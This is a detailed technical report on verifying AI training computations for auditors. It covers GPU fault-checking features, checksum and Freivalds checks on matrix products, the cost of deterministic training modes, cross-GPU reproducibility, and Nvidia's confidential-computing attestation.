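
Some commercial GPU designs offer selectable checking, though for car displays rather than AI training. One example is Tile Region Protection from Imagination, which designs GPUs for other firms' chips. As AnandTech's *Introducing BXS Series* explains, software can mark part of the screen as safety-critical, and the GPU checks that it has drawn that part correctly. The marked region could include a warning light but not a map. Brash's *Automotive GPU* describes the feature as a way to avoid unnecessary duplication when the GPU draws an image twice. If a tenth of the screen is critical, the GPU does about 10% more drawing instead of 100% more.

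Imagination's other safety features include small duplicated circuits and tests that run while parts of the GPU are idle. The company claims that such measures add 10% to the area of a newer design and have almost no effect on its speed, whereas a second core in lockstep would double the area and repeating the work would halve the speed. These vendor figures apply to level B of the car industry's safety scale, not the stricter level D.

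#### Google's TPUs

Ironwood's matrix unit has a redundant row that replaces a faulty one. This is the first of three Ironwood features that might look like a checked matrix mode, but Google doesn't describe the row as a check on the others. Jouppi and colleagues compare it to the spare rows that memory makers add so that a chip with a defect is still usable, and *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) lists this kind of repair as a way to improve manufacturing yield.

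The second is a self-test engine inside the matrix unit. It runs test patterns during manufacturing, before deployment and at intervals in service. This can find a defective multiplier, but it does not check the calculations in the training run itself. Standard synthetic tests missed most of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

The third feature does check real work, but in the vector unit, which handles operations such as normalisation. An Ironwood instruction has slots for several operations, and some of these slots are often empty. The hardware picks instructions at random and repeats some of their operations in the empty slots, on a neighbouring part of the unit. Google reports no loss of speed and says the feature has found defective chips that every other test missed.

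This works because the vector unit has idle slots. A matrix unit in a well-run training job has fewer, so repeating its work would be more likely to slow the job down. Random sampling is also better at catching persistent defects than transient errors, which will probably fall between samples. Google describes the replay unit as automatic and doesn't mention a setting that would extend it to every operation.

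#### Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for training, has error-correcting codes on its memory but apparently no equivalent check on the arithmetic in its matrix units. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* describes how a particle strike can flip a bit in a sum inside the addition logic, where no code covers the value. The GPU then writes the wrong sum to memory, where the error-correcting code preserves it like any other value.

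A trainer could imitate comparison mode in software by calculating each product twice and comparing the results. The second calculation would need to run on different hardware, because some of ByteDance's defective GPUs produced the same wrong result every time. RedMulE-FT and Safe-NEureka meet this condition because they always calculate the two copies on different units.

ByteDance instead repeats the work after something goes wrong. Its diagnosis system, SDCHunter, replays the training workload and data that triggered a failure until it finds the faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues report that it has handled 40 incidents in production. The replay runs on ordinary GPUs at full speed and adds no overhead while training goes well, but it starts only when somebody notices a problem.

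## Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Tedeschi and colleagues measured a 48% loss of speed when the units of a matrix engine were paired to do each calculation twice. A matrix product can be checked with far less work by testing a few of the simple equations that its entries have to satisfy. Ordinary software can do this on existing chips.

### Row and column checksums

Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced one such method in 1984, under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance. It uses two ways to find the row sums of a product C = AB. One is to calculate C and add up each row. The other is to add up each row of B and multiply A by the resulting single column, which is much quicker. Column sums work the same way, starting from the columns of A.

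In this example, a fault flips one bit of the last entry and turns 50 (110010) into 58 (111010):

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     correct C = 19 22     returned C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8                 43 50                  43 58

row sums of B            5 + 6 = 11           7 + 8 = 15
predicted row sums       1×11 + 2×15 = 41     3×11 + 4×15 = 93
actual row sums          19 + 22 = 41         43 + 58 = 101

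column sums of A         1 + 3 = 4            2 + 4 = 6
predicted column sums    4×5 + 6×7 = 62       4×6 + 6×8 = 72
actual column sums       19 + 43 = 62         22 + 58 = 80
```

Row 2 and column 2 are both 8 too high. The wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 8 restores the 50.

Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) explain in *V-ABFT* that a second set of row sums can replace the column sums. These sums weight each entry by its column number, so the first column counts once, the second twice, and so on. The weighted sum of row 2 should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143 but is 43 + 2 × 58 = 159, which is 16 too high. Dividing 16 by the ordinary difference of 8 gives 2, the column of the error. This works only if each row has at most one error, because two errors would both affect the differences and could give the wrong column.

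### Freivalds' check

The row checksum multiplies both sides of C = AB by a column of ones. Freivalds' check uses a random column r instead and compares A(Br) with Cr. Since Br is a single column, the check never multiplies two full matrices.

If C is correct, the two sides are equal. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, d. Suppose a coin flip sets each entry of r to 0 or 1. Flipping the entry of r that multiplies d changes one entry of Dr by d, so at most one of the two choices can make Dr zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. With k independent vectors, the probability is at most 1/2ᵏ, about one in a thousand for 10 vectors and one in a trillion for 40.

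Choosing the entries of r from a larger set makes the check faster. *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for verifying language-model calculations done on another machine, uses a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements and no rounding. One vector then misses an error with probability at most one over the field's size, or one in two billion for a field of two billion elements.

For square matrices with n = 8,192, the operations are:

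```
full product    2n³ = 2 × 8,192³        about 1.1 trillion
one check       3 × 2n² = 6 × 8,192²    about 0.4 billion
ratio           6n² / 2n³ = 3/n         about 0.04%
```

The 3 stands for the three multiplications of a matrix by a column, Br, A(Br) and Cr. If A is M by K and B is K by N, the ratio becomes 1/M + 1/K + 1/N, so the smallest dimension affects it most. Attention compares 4,096 words with each other using perhaps 128 numbers per word, which gives a ratio of about 0.8%. If B is a single column, the check takes as much work as the product.

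### Why the measured overhead is higher

Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, timed the check on several chips using 32-bit numbers and ten random vectors. The table gives the time as a share of the time for the product. The second column is the share that the operation count alone would predict, 30/n:

| n | Predicted | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 185% | 330% |
| 4,096 | 0.73% | 8.1% | 14.3% |
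| 8,192 | 0.37% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 16,384 | 0.18% | 1.06% | 1.25% |
| 32,768 | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.59% |

At n = 8,192, the check on the H100 takes about seven times as long as predicted because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Each matrix holds 67 million numbers, or 268 megabytes. The full product can use every number thousands of times, which keeps the multipliers busy. A check with one vector uses each number once, so the multipliers are mostly idle while data arrives from memory.

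Processing ten vectors one after another took 16% as long as the matrix product. A single vector therefore probably takes about 1.6%, more than 40 times the 0.04% calculated above. Processing all ten together cut the total to 2.5%, because the chip could use each number ten times after loading it.

The overhead is higher in the 16-bit formats common in training, because the GPU's matrix units speed up the full product much more than the check. At n = 32,768 on the H100, it rises from 0.48% to 2.69%. If it doubles whenever n halves, it would be about 11% at n = 8,192, which is no longer negligible but still much less than the overhead of repeating the product.

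### Rounding and the threshold

With exact arithmetic, any difference between the two sides of the check proves an error. In training, chips round their results, and the rounding happens at different points on each side, so the two sides differ slightly even on healthy hardware. The check therefore has to ignore differences below some threshold.

Bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used in training, has only seven bits for a number's digits (the mantissa), so between 128 and 256 it can store only whole numbers. Suppose a row of C should contain 200.4 and 150.3. The chip stores 200 and 150, which add up to 350, while the checksum gives 350.7. A threshold of 1 keeps this 0.7 difference from causing a false alarm. But if a fault then changes the 200 to 201, the difference shrinks to 0.3 and the check misses the error.

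#### A test on defective machines

A common threshold for the check grows with Ku, where K is the number of products added up for each entry and u is the relative rounding step of the format. The theory behind it holds only when Ku is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports Ku as 0.0005 in a 32-bit format and about 32 in bfloat16. In bfloat16, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

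The researchers therefore tested checksums in 32-bit training on their 15 defective machines. The check raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the others. They suggest that the errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold, that the check may have slowed the chips enough to make faults rarer, or that the faults may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. ByteDance's finding that most of its defective GPUs first failed in other operations fits the third explanation.

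This result deserves more weight than the high detection rates below, which all come from artificial errors on presumably healthy hardware.

#### Better thresholds

Gao and colleagues calculate a threshold for each row from the average, largest and smallest values in the matrices. In bfloat16, the threshold is 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method. The check raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. It caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, but only 0% to 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit, depending on the data.

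Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 products on one older Nvidia GPU, the T4. By extending the pattern of the largest differences, he set a threshold meant to give one false alarm per million products. He then flipped single bits in finished products:

| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Upper exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
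| Lower exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper mantissa bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lower mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

Overall, the check caught 76% of the exponent flips, short of the 90% target that Khosla set before collecting data. The undetected flips in the lower mantissa bits changed an entry by up to about 3%.

Khosla found no change in detection when K grew from 512 to 8,192, but Gao and colleagues found that detection of one exponent bit fell from 73% to 40% when K grew from 1,024 to 4,096. The results probably differ because Khosla measured a new threshold for each matrix size, while the calculated threshold becomes looser as matrices grow.

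Using more random vectors doesn't solve the problem. Veit planted single errors of known size and ran the check with 20 vectors. It found no errors at or below half the threshold, and all errors at or above 1.5 times the threshold. The 1/2ᵏ bound is therefore a poor guide to whether the check will catch errors that rounding could hide.

Matrix units typically add up products in a 32-bit format and round only the final sum to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than checking after it.

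### Random faults and deliberate errors

A column of ones is good enough against random faults, which are unlikely to pass both row and column checksums. To pass both, a fault would have to change at least four entries by amounts that cancel, such as +8 and −8 in one row and −8 and +8 in the same columns of another.

A dishonest trainer can do it on purpose, and a random vector does not help if the trainer knows it in advance. Suppose r is (1, 3) and the correct second row of C is 43, 50. The trainer adds 3 to the first entry and subtracts 1 from the second:

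```
correct row    43, 50    43×1 + 50×3 = 193
altered row    46, 49    46×1 + 49×3 = 193
```

The auditor therefore has to choose r after the trainer has fixed all three matrices. The trainer could publish a commitment to A, B and C, then receive r as a challenge. Someone other than the trainer also has to do the comparison, or at least verify it.

With this check, the auditor avoids most of the arithmetic but still needs all three matrices in full. At n = 8,192, they take up about 400 megabytes in a 16-bit format, and they contain model weights and values calculated from the training data. An auditor could reduce the amount of data needed by using proofs over sampled entries.

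The check shows only that C is the product of A and B, within the threshold. A run with an undeclared learning rate or dataset would still pass, so the auditor also has to verify where A and B came from.

### Systems for attention and training

*ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds checksums to the six matrix products in attention. It targets errors that produce infinity, NaN or extremely large numbers. The usual method of locating an error fails on these values because it relies on division, and dividing infinity by infinity gives no position. The software instead searches the affected row or column for the extreme value, then reconstructs the correct one from the checksum and the remaining entries. To save time, it carries checksums from one product to the next and checks them only at the end of each of three sections.

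The researchers injected errors one at a time while fine-tuning four small language models, and the software corrected all of them. It added about 11% to the time for attention and 7% to the whole training step. That result applies only to extreme errors, though. In the simulated faults that Tung and colleagues studied, only about 1% of silent errors produced infinity or NaN.

#### Attention that never stores its products

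Many GPUs now run a fused form of attention, which combines the steps and never stores the intermediate table of scores, so that table has to be checked during the calculation. *FT-Transformer* (2025) does this in software with checksums arranged to suit the GPU's matrix units. The softmax, which comes between the two matrix products, turns scores into weights using exponentials. Checksums don't carry through it, because the exponential of a sum is not the sum of the exponentials. The software therefore limits the softmax values to a plausible range, which is a weaker check.

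*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) builds the check into the circuits of a special-purpose accelerator. For each word's query, the hardware predicts the sum of the outputs, updating the prediction block by block as it computes the outputs. At the end, it compares the prediction with the actual sum.

#### Checking after an ordinary product

For other layers, *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) describes a check that runs after an unmodified product from Nvidia's own library. The check gives rows and columns random signs, sorts them into groups and compares sums for each group, so it can locate several errors at once. On an H100, the products take 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds and the check takes 0.78 to 3.06, so checking the smallest product takes longer than computing it.

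The program also has to request 32-bit results and round them later, which increases memory traffic. The researchers estimate that the extra traffic adds 11% to the time when K is 4,096 and 58% when K is 768. Their timings assume that the weights stay the same between calls, which lets the program reuse part of the work. In training, the program would have to redo that part after every weight update.

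They also found a weakness in the usual way of testing such systems, which is to inject errors into the finished matrix product. Their software located and repaired every error when they flipped bits there. With the same settings, it repaired only 55% when they flipped bits during the addition, where the errors were often only 2% to 9% of the size of a typical entry. Using finer groups brought the repair rate back to 100%. Khosla and Liang's group both injected errors into finished results, so their detection rates may be too high for faults inside the matrix unit.

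#### Repeating only the vulnerable part

Xia and colleagues avoid the threshold by repeating only the calculations that produce queries and keys. The software reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint and compares the two runs. Both runs do the same operations, so the fingerprints should match exactly, and even a flip in the lowest mantissa bit would cause a mismatch. The repetition can miss persistent faults because it runs on the same GPU. For the rest of the forward pass, the software checks for unusual jumps in the size of values compared with other GPUs. The whole system slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

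#### Which checks can be switched off

Liang and colleagues provide the most explicit switch, a separate checking frequency for each of their three sections, where 0.5 means every other run and 0 means never. At the fault rates they assumed, choosing these frequencies well kept the overhead below 3.6%. Napolean's check is a separate step that a program can leave out. Gao and colleagues built theirs into the multiplication software for Huawei's Ascend chips, where it makes products take 11.98% longer on average. A trainer could skip it by calling an ordinary multiplication routine instead. All these switches are in the trainer's software, and none of the systems signs a record of when the check was on.

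Of these systems, only the attention accelerator does the check in hardware. Turning the check off would probably gain little speed, because the checking circuits run alongside the main calculation and can't do other work. In a paired matrix engine, by contrast, fast mode switches every checking unit back to the main calculation.

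## Repeatable modes and what they cost in training

A checksum on a matrix product has to tolerate small rounding differences, so it can miss small errors. Repeatable mode makes reruns round the same way, so an auditor can rerun part of a job and require identical bits. Training software doesn't normally give repeatable results, because a GPU works fastest when its parts can finish in any order.

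### Why two honest runs differ

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the result can depend on the order of the additions. The standard 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so around 100,000,000 it can store only multiples of 8. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore has no effect, and the same three numbers give two different sums:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  100,000,000 − 100,000,000  =  0
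(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  0 + 1                      =  1
```

The chip rounds correctly in both cases. The differences in training are usually much smaller than this, but they are easy to produce. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated one attention backward pass ten times on identical inputs. The largest difference in any gradient averaged 0.00024, or 0.00049 with a causal mask, which most language models use so that each word can draw only on earlier words. The weight update then carries such differences into the next step.

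### Where the order can change

A GPU runs each kernel (a routine such as a matrix multiplication) on many small processors at once. When several processors compute parts of the same sum, the simplest fast way to combine them is atomic addition, in which each processor adds its part to a total in memory as soon as it finishes. This prevents processors from overwriting each other's work, but the order of the additions can vary from run to run because it depends on small delays in scheduling and memory access.

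Processors can add numbers in a fixed order and still work in parallel. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) compares several ways to add numbers on a GPU. Giving the whole sum to one thread is repeatable but slow. Adding in a fixed tree, such as (a + b) + (c + d), is also repeatable, and the GPU can add both pairs at the same time.

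Few kernels seem to need changing to make training repeatable. *RESOLVE* (2026), which describes a tool for checking GPU kernels, found floating-point atomic addition in only one of its 100 benchmark kernels. Qiang and colleagues explain why most of a training step is already close to repeatable. A matrix product varies between runs only if the GPU divides the sum for one output among several processors, a technique called split-K. Large training batches contain enough separate outputs to keep every processor busy, so software can turn split-K off with little loss of speed. Normalisation and the forward pass of attention usually finish each sum on one processor.

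The backward pass of attention is the main exception. It computes gradients for the queries, keys and values. Each processor on the GPU gets a block of keys and values and can add up the gradients for that block by itself. But the gradient for a query depends on every block of keys, so many processors have to add to the same total, which the usual software does with atomic addition.

The same problem arises between chips when they combine their gradients. The communication library can pass partial sums around a ring, combine them in a tree, or have the switch between the GPUs add them, and each method can round differently. Rounding also changes if a job loses some chips and continues with fewer, because the remaining chips group the examples differently.

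Training runs can vary even on identical hardware, and using different GPU models adds further differences. GPU models differ in their number of processors and cache sizes, and software divides the work to suit each one. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three GPU models with the same software, seed and data order. Each GPU model could repeat its own run exactly, but the weights on different GPU models drifted further apart as training continued. With the same seed, five GPU models produced identical random numbers only in batches of up to 40,960, so the researchers had to generate longer sequences in pieces.

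### What a repeatable setting changes

On current GPUs, repeatable mode is a set of software settings rather than a hardware switch. The software must use the same kernels every time instead of choosing whichever looks fastest. Each kernel must add numbers in a fixed order, and the chips must exchange data in a fixed pattern. Random seeds and the order of the training examples must also stay the same.

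The trainer controls all these settings. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) turned on the deterministic option in the widely used attention program FlashAttention-2, pinned the algorithms in Nvidia's matrix library and fixed the method for sums between GPUs. Their software framework, PyTorch, has a single switch that allows only deterministic algorithms, but they chose individual settings to get faster kernels.

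An auditor needs to know these choices to repeat them, so the training specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose includes the GPU model, the matrix algorithm, the version of the attention program, and the order of additions within and between chips.

Unlike with paired cores, the auditor doesn't need a trusted signal that repeatable mode was on, because a trainer who claimed to use it but ran in fast mode would produce bits that the auditor couldn't reproduce. However, the trainer has to turn the mode on before knowing which steps the auditor will pick. If any step might be audited, every step has to run in repeatable mode, which slows the whole run.

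### The cost on one GPU model

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of repeatable modes while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. They used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores a share of the weights and collects the rest when needed.

| Words or word pieces per sequence | Fast mode, ms per step | Repeatable mode, ms per step | Extra time |
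|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 | 540.3 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 | 1,038.0 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 | 1,222.0 | 8.2% |

The matrix products account for about 0.8 percentage points of the extra time, and communication for almost none. The rest comes mainly from attention's backward pass, which reportedly takes 23% to 82% longer in repeatable mode, and the slowdown grows with sequence length. If the smallest and largest attention slowdowns match the smallest and largest overall slowdowns, that pass took up only about 3% of a fast step at the shortest length and 9% at the longest, which is why its slowdown has a small effect overall. Training on even longer sequences would probably add more than 8.2% to the time.

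The researchers apply the same percentages to a $100 million training run for a 405-billion-parameter model, which gives a cost of $1.6 million to $8.2 million. This extrapolates a long way from eight GPUs. Attention would probably take a smaller share of the time in the larger model at the same sequence length, because the work in the other matrix products grows faster with the width of the network. But a model of that size would need more kinds of communication, some of which run much slower when made repeatable.

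#### Sums between GPUs

The hardest case is tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs in one server. The GPUs must then add up their partial results in every layer. In tests, Nvidia's default method gave varying results for messages above 128 megabytes. The repeatable alternatives lost 64% or 89% of the bandwidth, so the same transfer would take about 2.8 or 9 times as long.

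Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet tested the effect on a full training step, and their estimates differ. They write in one place that the faster alternative could make the step 6% to 10% longer, and in another that the effect would probably be small because the GPUs can compute while they communicate. They propose a custom program that always adds in the same order and uses the fixed layout of eight GPUs in a server, and they expect it to remove most of the slowdown.

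Sums between servers were repeatable with the default settings, but the test used only two servers. Adding two numbers gives the same result in either order, so a test with more servers would be more demanding.

The near-zero communication overhead in the main experiment also depends on a method that may not always give repeatable results. In this method, the switch adds the numbers as they pass through it. The researchers found the results repeatable, but according to *Purlin* (2026), which presents another way to program exchanges between GPUs, the switch adds in an unspecified order and repeatable results aren't guaranteed. The switch could use the same order throughout a test even if that order isn't guaranteed. The guarantee matters to an auditor because a rare change of order would make an honest trainer's record look false.

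#### Faster attention in a fixed order

Qiang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, worked on the most time-consuming part, attention's backward pass. FlashAttention-3, the successor to the program in the Llama experiment, has a deterministic option that makes processors add to each query's total in a fixed order. On Nvidia's H800, this option cut throughput by up to 37.9%, so the pass took up to 61% longer. This slowdown is within the 23% to 82% range that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues gave, although the programs and GPUs differ.

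Much of the loss comes from waiting. Suppose two processors each have to contribute to the totals for queries Q1 and Q2:

```
                          first    second
original   processor A     Q1       Q2
           processor B     Q1       Q2
shifted    processor A     Q1       Q2
           processor B     Q2       Q1
```

In the original schedule, both processors finish their part of Q1 at the same time, so B has to wait until A has added its part. In the shifted schedule, they always work on different totals, so neither has to wait. A adds to Q1 before B does, and B adds to Q2 before A does. This order is also fixed, so the results are still repeatable.

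Causal masks make the waiting worse because they leave the processors with unequal amounts of work. The mask removes about half of the calculation, but in a simplified model of FlashAttention-3, waiting uses up nearly all the time saved. With 128 processors, each attention head (one of the parallel copies of attention in a layer) takes about 128 units of time in this model. Pairing long tasks with short ones reduces that to 64.5.

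The measured gains were much smaller, with the new schedules making the backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic option. Even if the largest gain applied where the loss had been largest, the pass would reach only about 80% of its speed in fast mode. In some settings, the schedule that was best in theory needed more registers than the GPU had available, and a simpler one ran faster. With very long sequences and no mask, the time processors spent signalling to each other outweighed the gain.

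For a complete transformer block (attention and its accompanying layers), the improvement averaged about 5%. Qiang and colleagues report that this matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs. They also say deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry because it helps engineers find the cause of unstable runs. If so, some trainers already accept the slowdown of repeatable mode for their own reasons, and an auditor could benefit from it with little further slowdown.

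### Reproducing a run on a different GPU model

These settings help only if the auditor has the same kind of GPU. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues designed a method for auditors with a different kind. The trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding removes nearly all of them.

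It fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. To see how, imagine rounding to whole numbers:

| | Trainer's result | Auditor's result | Trainer's log | Value both use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a boundary | 2.4999, rounds to 2 | 2.5001, rounds to 3 | Down | 2 |
| Near a whole number | 3.0001, rounds to 3 | 2.9999, rounds to 3 | Ignore | 3 |

In the first row, the auditor follows the log and rounds down to 2. In the second row, copying the trainer's direction would be a mistake, because rounding 2.9999 down also gives 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only when the result is further than a threshold from the rounded value. The threshold must be large enough to cover the greatest difference between GPUs and small enough that the log still includes every borderline value.

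#### The experiments

The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuned the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. They used three Nvidia GPUs of different designs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. The auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for every pairing. With rounding but no log, the weights drifted apart.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
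| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Log entries per step | About 456 million | About 92 million |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Entries that changed the auditor's rounding | About 25 | About 21 |
| Time without the method | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

Each log entry is one of three values: up, down or ignore. Five entries have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, so they fit in one byte, which can hold 256 different values. This packing shrinks the log to less than half its original size. An earlier method that saved the weights at every step would have needed 2.78 gigabytes per step for GPT-2, about 140 times as much.

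The log is still impractical for a large run. Each GPT-2 step processed eight sequences of 64 tokens (words or word pieces), so the log takes up about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, training even this very small model on a trillion tokens would produce 39 petabytes. Nearly all of it would be useless, since the auditor needs only about 20 entries per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits or fewer, removed the need for corrections in these experiments but made training slower.

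The time figures in the table may also leave out a large slowdown. The baseline is training without rounding or disk writes. If that baseline already used 64-bit arithmetic, the figures don't include the extra time 64-bit arithmetic takes. Large models normally train in 16-bit formats, which datacentre GPUs process many times faster.

#### What a trainer could do with the log

The log gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. A trainer that knows the auditor's GPU can find the borderline values and choose how to round each one. With 20 of them, it could choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) versions of the result. Every version would come from the declared program and data, so Srivastava and colleagues think a trainer is unlikely to be able to insert a chosen backdoor this way. They found that changing the order of the training examples moved the weights over 100 times as far as changing the GPU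 did. But that comparison involves accidental differences, and the researchers leave deliberate manipulation as an open question.

As written, the auditor's procedure follows the log without checking that the auditor's own result is near a rounding boundary. If the trainer falsely logged "down" for a result of 2.7, the auditor would round it to 2. The auditor should reject any logged correction where its own result is not near a boundary, and be suspicious of any step with far more corrections than usual.

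### Fixing the order on every GPU

*Optimistic Verifiable Training* corrects differences after they occur, whereas *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) prevents them with a library called RepOps, which makes every GPU add in the same order. To multiply two matrices, RepOps calculates different outputs in parallel but adds the products for each output one after another. It therefore needs no log or extra precision. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company that wants to spread training across computers whose owners don't trust each other.

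The simplicity comes at a high price in speed. The table gives the extra time compared with ordinary PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Task | Nvidia T4 | Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 258% | 312% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion parameters | 374% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion parameters | – | 126% |

The 67% result is the most encouraging, but the next larger model took more than twice as long as normal. For large matrix products alone, the paper gives figures from under 30% to 70% in different places. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 method added less time, but they object to the size of its log. They understate that problem because they attribute the 18 megabytes of log per step to a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, when the model in the experiment had 117 million.

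RepOps handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. It relies on all GPUs following the same standard for each operation, and Arun and colleagues found that support for the standard is less consistent in 16-bit formats. The matrix units that make 16-bit training fast are a particular obstacle because, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, different designs add and round differently inside these units, where software can't change the order. An auditor with the same GPU model avoids this problem, which probably explains much of the gap between an overhead of a few percent and one of 67% or more.

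Later systems for running trained models suggest that part of the slowdown is avoidable. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, which splits a long sum among processors in a way that depends only on the sum's length. For example, it might always divide a sum of a given length into four parts and add the parts in order, however many processors the GPU has. The results are then the same on every GPU model that follows the standard for 32-bit arithmetic. ReproFuse's attention and normalisation results could still differ between GPU models.

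*EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic matrix kernels reach 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's library on H100-generation GPUs. This figure is the developer's own and, like ReproFuse, concerns running a model rather than training one.

### Accepting small differences

An auditor could also accept results that are not bit-for-bit identical. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts a result if the output of every operation in the network is close enough to the auditor's own. It uses two error limits. The first is the largest error that correct rounding could cause, which is safe for honest operators but very loose. The second is based on the measured variation in results across four GPU models, and it is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models.

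The system adds little running time because the operator can keep using ordinary fast kernels. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, it added 0.3%. The researchers also simulated attackers who changed intermediate values as much as the limits allowed to alter the final answer. With the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded with the measured limits, and the system didn't reject any honest results. However, using the measured limits to settle a dispute requires a committee with an honest majority, because those limits are statistical and don't follow from the arithmetic standard.

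Yao and colleagues tested trained models, and extending the method to training would be harder. Since honest runs on different GPUs drift apart, an auditor couldn't compare the final weights after thousands of steps. The auditor would have to start from weights that the trainer had saved and compare one step at a time. Unlike exact matching, comparison within a limit would let a trainer make a small change in the same direction at every step. Those changes could add up over the run, a risk that doesn't arise when a model answers one question.

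### Deterministic hardware

Chip designers could instead build the fixed order into the GPU. *Deterministic execution on GPU architectures* (2013), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, presents GPUDet, a modified GPU that gives repeatable results even for programs that don't control their own order of operations. In simulations, GPUDet took twice as long as an ordinary GPU on average, but only 4% longer for some programs dominated by arithmetic.

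A later design controls the order of atomic operations but not of other memory accesses. In simulations of programs with many atomic operations, it was 23% slower than an ordinary GPU on average and about four times as fast as GPUDet.

Neither simulation involved training a large language model, and GPUDet predates the matrix units in today's GPUs. Training is mostly arithmetic, so its slowdown might be closer to 4% than to twofold. But software settings already keep the slowdown to between 1.6% and 8.2% on unmodified GPUs, so a hardware mode would gain little speed. Its main advantage would be that it also covers kernels that nobody has rewritten. It wouldn't make two different GPU models produce the same results, because each could have its own fixed order of operations.

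Some accelerators are deterministic by design. If the compiler decides in advance when each unit will calculate and when each value will move, no processor can finish early and change the order of a sum. Groq, which makes chips for running trained models, took this approach. Such a chip has no faster, less predictable mode, so users don't give up speed by choosing repeatability. The design is less flexible, though, because the compiler has to know the timing of the whole program beforehand.

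Integer arithmetic would make matrix products repeatable on any chip, because integers add up to the same total in any order. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of more than 130,000 products of 8-bit numbers without overflowing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that current Nvidia GPUs support integer matrix multiplication, but that no leading model is trained entirely with it. The 8-bit and 4-bit formats increasingly used in training are mostly floating-point, so their sums still need a fixed order to be repeatable.

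## Attested modes on datacentre GPUs

An auditor who relies on repeatable mode has to rerun some of the work. Attested mode provides evidence without a rerun, and some datacentre GPUs already have it as a setting. Nvidia sells it as confidential computing, for customers who rent machines from operators they don't fully trust. The hardware keeps the customer's program and data unreadable to the operator and signs a statement that lets the customer check remotely that the protection is on.

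In a training audit, the trainer is often both the customer and the operator, so it has no need to hide data from itself. The signed statement is the part that helps the auditor, but getting it requires turning encryption on. Confidential computing protects a program from the machine's owner. In an audit, the likely cheat is the program's author, and confidential computing doesn't stop the author from loading an undeclared program.

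### The settings and the switch

A suitable Intel or AMD CPU, the general-purpose processor that controls the GPUs, runs the customer's work in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the operator can't read or alter. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia extended this protection to the GPU, starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The H100 has three settings, according to Nvidia's developer blog. The protections are all inactive in the off setting and all active in the on setting. The on setting also disables the GPU's performance counters, which record how busy its parts are and could leak information about the data. A developer setting follows the same workflow as the on setting, but with the counters on and the security protections off, so that engineers can find what slows a program down. An auditor might want those counters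 as evidence of how much computing a chip has done, but they are unavailable in the only setting that passes attestation.

Other choices concern how many GPUs share one protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list these combinations:

| Generation | GPUs in one virtual machine | Link between CPU and GPU | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
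| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
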